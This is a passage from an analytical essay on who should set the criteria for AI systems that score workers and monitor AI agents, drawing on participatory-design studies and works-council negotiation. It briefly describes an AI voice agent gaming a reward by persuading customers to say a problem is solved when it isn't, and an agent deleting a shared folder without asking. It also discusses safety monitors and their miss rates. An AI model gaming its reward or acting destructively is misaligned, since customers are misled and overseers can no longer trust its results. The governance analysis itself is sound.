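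Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an even more extreme result, that choices alone can't rule out that a person consistently picks what she likes least. Nobody believes this of call-centre agents, but ruling it out takes knowledge from outside the records. According to Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023), the power imbalance in workplaces makes it essential to ask who decides what the data means.

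Mei and Broyde warn against the same mistake in the study of regulation, where some scholars treat companies' compliance with EU law as approval of its values. Meta changed its data practices after the EU's privacy law came in, but it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid large fines for breaches. Its compliance shows that it wanted to avoid more fines.

Asking the agent directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available. After five years of nine-minute calls, an agent may sincerely prefer them, and a scorer trained on her work would hold recruits to that call length even though they never had the chance to form a different preference.

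Records are still useful as evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Raters may miss harm, for instance if most of them don't notice an insult to a minority. But a developer can only recognise this error if someone has stated the standard separately.

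### Rules written by the developer or employer

A company that writes the rules can be held to them. It is responsible if an agent gives a customer wrong information, so it has some claim to decide that accuracy matters more than charm. One author can change a rule in a day, and customers don't depend on what staff find convenient. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of raters.

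But the company writes the rules in its own interest, and agents who follow them to keep their jobs haven't endorsed them. Written rules also leave a lot open. An instruction to be "respectful" leaves the model to decide whether interrupting a customer who is repeating himself is disrespectful. *C3AI* (2025) reports earlier research in which a few general principles made a chatbot reasonably harmless, while specific ones were better at steering finer behaviour. It also notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a trained model follows each of its principles, so a good rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour, whoever wrote it.

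### Norms negotiated for a role

People can agree on a norm for different reasons. An agent may want the scorer to reward letting customers finish because it makes her day calmer, while her manager wants it because fewer customers ring back. They don't have to agree on what calm is worth in money. Such agreement is useful because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explains in its survey of formal models, no single objective can satisfy everyone when their aims conflict. Negotiation can also protect a minority by giving it a veto on one point, which averaging everyone's preferences doesn't do.

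One objection is that the two sides may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that where a system barely affects others, each party can run its own. The second reply doesn't help at work, where an agent can't choose her own scorer.

They also suggest aligning systems with norms that people *would* agree to if they bargained. Any agreement has gaps, so some guessing about what people would accept is unavoidable, but it is risky as a substitute for talks. An employer could use a language model to predict that its staff would accept the criteria, and never ask them. Germany's conciliation board is a better fallback because employee representatives sit on it.

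Unequal bargaining power is a more serious problem. If agents can't refuse, a negotiated norm may be the employer's rule with the agents' formal agreement added, and customers may be left out of the negotiation entirely. Even so, negotiated norms look like the best target for systems that judge people, provided the law sets a minimum that nobody can bargain away. The negotiators can use records as evidence, along with the agents' account of the conditions that produced those records.

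### Four attempts to turn people's views into a specification

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to recommend recipients.

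The participants built 23 models of their own views, one per person, except for a couple who shared one. They made 40 to 50 choices between imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as distance and poverty rate, and software estimated how much weight they gave each one. Most also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared the two, 10 preferred the learned model and five preferred their rules. One shelter director chose his rules even though they predicted 76% of his later choices, compared with 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should come from principles.

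For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for each rival ranked below it. The participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave 46% of the weight to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were three staff members, each had about five times the influence of a recipient's representative.

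Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research showing that training a reward model on many raters' choices also amounts to a Borda count. But chatbot raters usually don't know they are voting, and nobody asks them how much weight each group's votes should get.

On 1,760 past donations, the participants' algorithm would have spread food more evenly than the dispatchers did. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 when one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poor areas. Picking eligible recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so part of the gain came from not following the dispatchers' usual choices. But random picking would not have favoured poor areas. Lee and colleagues didn't test an algorithm designed by experts alone, so it's unclear how much participation added. The people who ate the food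 took no part, and pantry staff represented them.

In a later project, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, used a similar method with 25 shift workers, mostly from fast food and retail. Each worker built one model of the schedules they wanted and another of how a manager should share out shifts. The models of fair sharing predicted 84% of the workers' choices, but the schedule models predicted only 56%. Each choice was between two options, so random guessing would get 50%.

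The workers differed widely on which shifts they wanted but mostly agreed on how to allocate them, putting reliability and performance first and need second. This is encouraging for negotiated norms because people who want different things may still accept the same rule. Some workers also changed their minds during the exercise, including a woman who at first cared most about total hours and later cared most about working only on weekdays. Lee and colleagues suggest that shift workers may never have formed such preferences because their employers gave them so little choice. Old rotas would therefore have been a poor guide to what the woman wanted. The study didn't test the models in a real workplace.

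The other two exercises concern chatbots. Anthropic trains its models partly with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. A model compares possible answers against a principle, and training rewards the answers that fit it better. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for such a list. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and could add their own.

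The researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. This protects the smaller group. Suppose it makes up a third of voters, and 70% of it and 95% of the larger group support a statement. Overall support is about 87%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement is included, even though it is slightly less popular overall.

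About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories they tested, such as disability, and did about equally well on maths and general knowledge. Raters found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, and by that margin would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

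The researchers made many choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, reworded others and decided how many to keep. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the chatbot couldn't report anything. Whether and to whom a monitor reports is one of the main questions about it, so a similar exercise for monitors would have to keep that statement. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same raters' judgements, so the public's votes affected only the harmlessness training.

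Anthropic adopted little of this directly. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and gave their reasons. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model could have agreed with people for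 reasons unrelated to the Spec.

Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, considering, for example, whether a looser rule could allow large-scale manipulation. Participants never saw the Spec itself, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them, so this was a limited form of consultation. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have given a public panel the power to block a change.

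| Exercise | Who took part | What they supplied | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations, 2019 | Staff, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations | 23 models that vote | A dispatcher, after seeing the recommendations |
| Shift work, 2021 | 25 shift workers | Models of wishes and of fair sharing | Nobody, as it was a study |
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Statements and votes | Researchers, using a formula |
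| Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings and reasons | OpenAI's reviewers |

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticises projects of this kind for varying widely without shared principles, and that criticism applies to these four. None of them chose participants because an AI system had learned from their data. 412 Food Rescue involved people the algorithm would affect, and the chatbot developers sampled the public.

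People in a public sample can say whether a chatbot should be impartial, but they can't explain that raters rushed their comparisons to meet a quota. They also can't refuse on the contributors' behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them saying yes. The researchers suggest giving copyright holders a veto, which a sample of users could not provide because writers would be a small minority in it.

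Replacing the public with contributors would also leave people out, because many of those a model evaluates never supplied any data. It would be better for contributors to control how their records are reused and comment on the labels, while the people the model evaluates negotiate its criteria. A public sample is still a sensible choice for a general chatbot, which affects nearly everyone.

### Turning a works agreement into software

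If the telecoms company and its works council sign an agreement like the one sketched for Germany, engineers have to implement it. Some of its clauses are hard limits, and good results elsewhere cannot outweigh a breach of them. If the agreement excludes tone of voice, the engineers should give the scorer only the transcript. Setting the weight for tone to zero is less safe, because somebody can raise it later, and an agent's voice may still affect the model's answers to other questions if the model receives the audio.

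The criteria become a weighted sum. Suppose the two sides agree on four yes-or-no questions, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 4 × correct information + 3 × problem solved + 2 × customer could finish speaking + 1 × greeting

The software flags any call that scores below 7 out of 10. During a billing outage, an agent gives correct information and lets the customer finish, but she forgets the greeting and can't solve the problem, so she scores 6 and the software flags the call. Her representatives would point out that nobody could have solved the problem that day. The engineers can add "not applicable" as a third answer, which drops the question and rescales the rest, so she gets 6 out of 7, or 8.6 out of 10. The scorer then includes agents' knowledge of what the records miss.

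A weighted sum also lets a good answer cancel out a bad one. With the threshold at 6, an agent who gave wrong information would pass whenever everything else went well. If both sides think wrong information always needs a review, they should make it a hard limit instead of increasing its weight.

The company and the agents also need a way to settle the weights. If the company wants a weight of 3 for mentioning a further product and the agents want 0, averaging gives 1.5. But a company that expects averaging can ask for 6 and get the 3 it wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this incentive to exaggerate among the problems with maximising aggregate preferences. Either side can also overstate what it wants in a negotiation, but the other can demand reasons and refuse to sign.

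The threshold has to allow for a judge that is inconsistent, as the models were in the tests on call-centre transcripts. If an irrelevant detail had an 8% chance of changing each of the four answers, independently of the others, about 28% of calls would get at least one different answer. A person should therefore listen to a flagged call before the flag affects anyone's pay.

An appeal should correct the mark and record which question caused the mistake. If managers keep upholding appeals about the same question, both sides should reword it. Training the scorer directly on successful appeals would be a mistake because confident agents appeal more often, so it would learn mostly from their calls. Adding a random sample of undisputed calls would reduce that bias.

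Whether an update triggers new talks should depend on the number of changed verdicts as well as total flags, because the old and new versions might each flag 67 of the same 1,000 test calls but disagree about 40 of those calls. The Institute for the Future of Work warns of "fossilised" preference models trained on outdated data, so the agreement should also expire after a couple of years, even if the software stays the same. By then, some of the agents will have had no part in the original talks.

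An agreement about scoring people is not enough to make the scores an alignment target for an AI system. If the company trains an AI voice agent on the scorer's marks, training will push it towards whatever gets ten points, which might include persuading customers to say their problem is solved when it isn't. Human agents can game a score too, but they have other reasons to treat callers decently. Customers also had no part in the agreement. The company should therefore have to hold new talks, with someone representing customers, before it uses the scores as a reward.

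### Who decides what a safety monitor detects

A monitor that checks AI agents for dangerous actions is hard to negotiate over because it intrudes on the staff whose sessions it reads, while any harm from what it misses may fall on customers or the public. A safety team that discovers a new kind of fault also can't wait months for a conciliation board before looking for it.

One possible solution is to divide the decisions. Those responsible for safety would choose what the monitor detects and how sensitive it is. The people whose sessions are logged would, through their representatives, help decide how long the company keeps the sessions, who may see them, and whether it may use them to judge staff or train other models. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) is a partial precedent because it combines the public's wishes with experts' knowledge of how to meet them.

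The division works well for an ordinary accident, such as an AI agent deleting the shared folder on an employee's careless instruction. The safety team needs the session to find out why the agent didn't ask first, but it doesn't need to identify the employee to her manager. The division works less well when an engineer tells the agent to copy customers' records to his private account. The company has to act on that, so the agreement needs an exception for deliberate and serious wrongdoing. Before anyone uses a flag in a disciplinary case, a person should confirm it and an employee representative should see the evidence.

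Staff and the safety team have conflicting interests in how long the company keeps sessions. Suppose staff use AI agents in 100,000 sessions a week, the monitor flags 1,000, and staff want the company to delete the other 99,000 after a month. To learn what the monitor misses, the safety team reads 1,000 of the unflagged sessions at random and finds nothing wrong. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 300 missed sessions a week. If the team later learns of a new fault, it will want to search old sessions, which it cannot do if the company has deleted them. The two sides could agree to store old sessions without names and open them only for a stated safety search that the council can check afterwards.

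Experience in aviation suggests that it is worth promising people they won't be punished, even if safety teams worry that this will make them careless. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about hazards they would otherwise miss. If a safety team fears that representatives will hold up an urgent investigation, the agreement can let the team open the sessions at once and justify it to the council within a few days.

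The staff have a stronger objection: choosing what to detect gives the safety team power over them. A category such as "sharing internal information" could flag an employee who is preparing a complaint to a regulator, and the safety team works for the employer she is complaining about. Staff representatives should therefore see the list of categories, though not the detection methods, and be able to veto any that cover lawful conduct such as whistleblowing or union activity. The veto reduces the safety team's half of the decisions but leaves the team free to look for dangerous behaviour by AI systems.

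Staff also have good reason to doubt the company's promise not to use the records against them, as Meta's employees did. The company can make the promise easier to check by keeping the sessions in a separate system that managers can't open and letting the council read the access log.

This division suits only monitors that log people incidentally. It doesn't suit a bank's fraud monitor, which exists to judge the traders, or a call scorer, which judges ordinary work. A call scorer also has no comparable need for secrecy, so the call agents should negotiate its criteria themselves.

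A company that monitors its AI system's answers incidentally logs its chatbot users too, but those users have no council to make decisions jointly with the company. A regulator could limit how long the company keeps their chats and what else it uses them for. Trustees acting for users could bargain over the same questions, but only if the company had some reason to negotiate with them.
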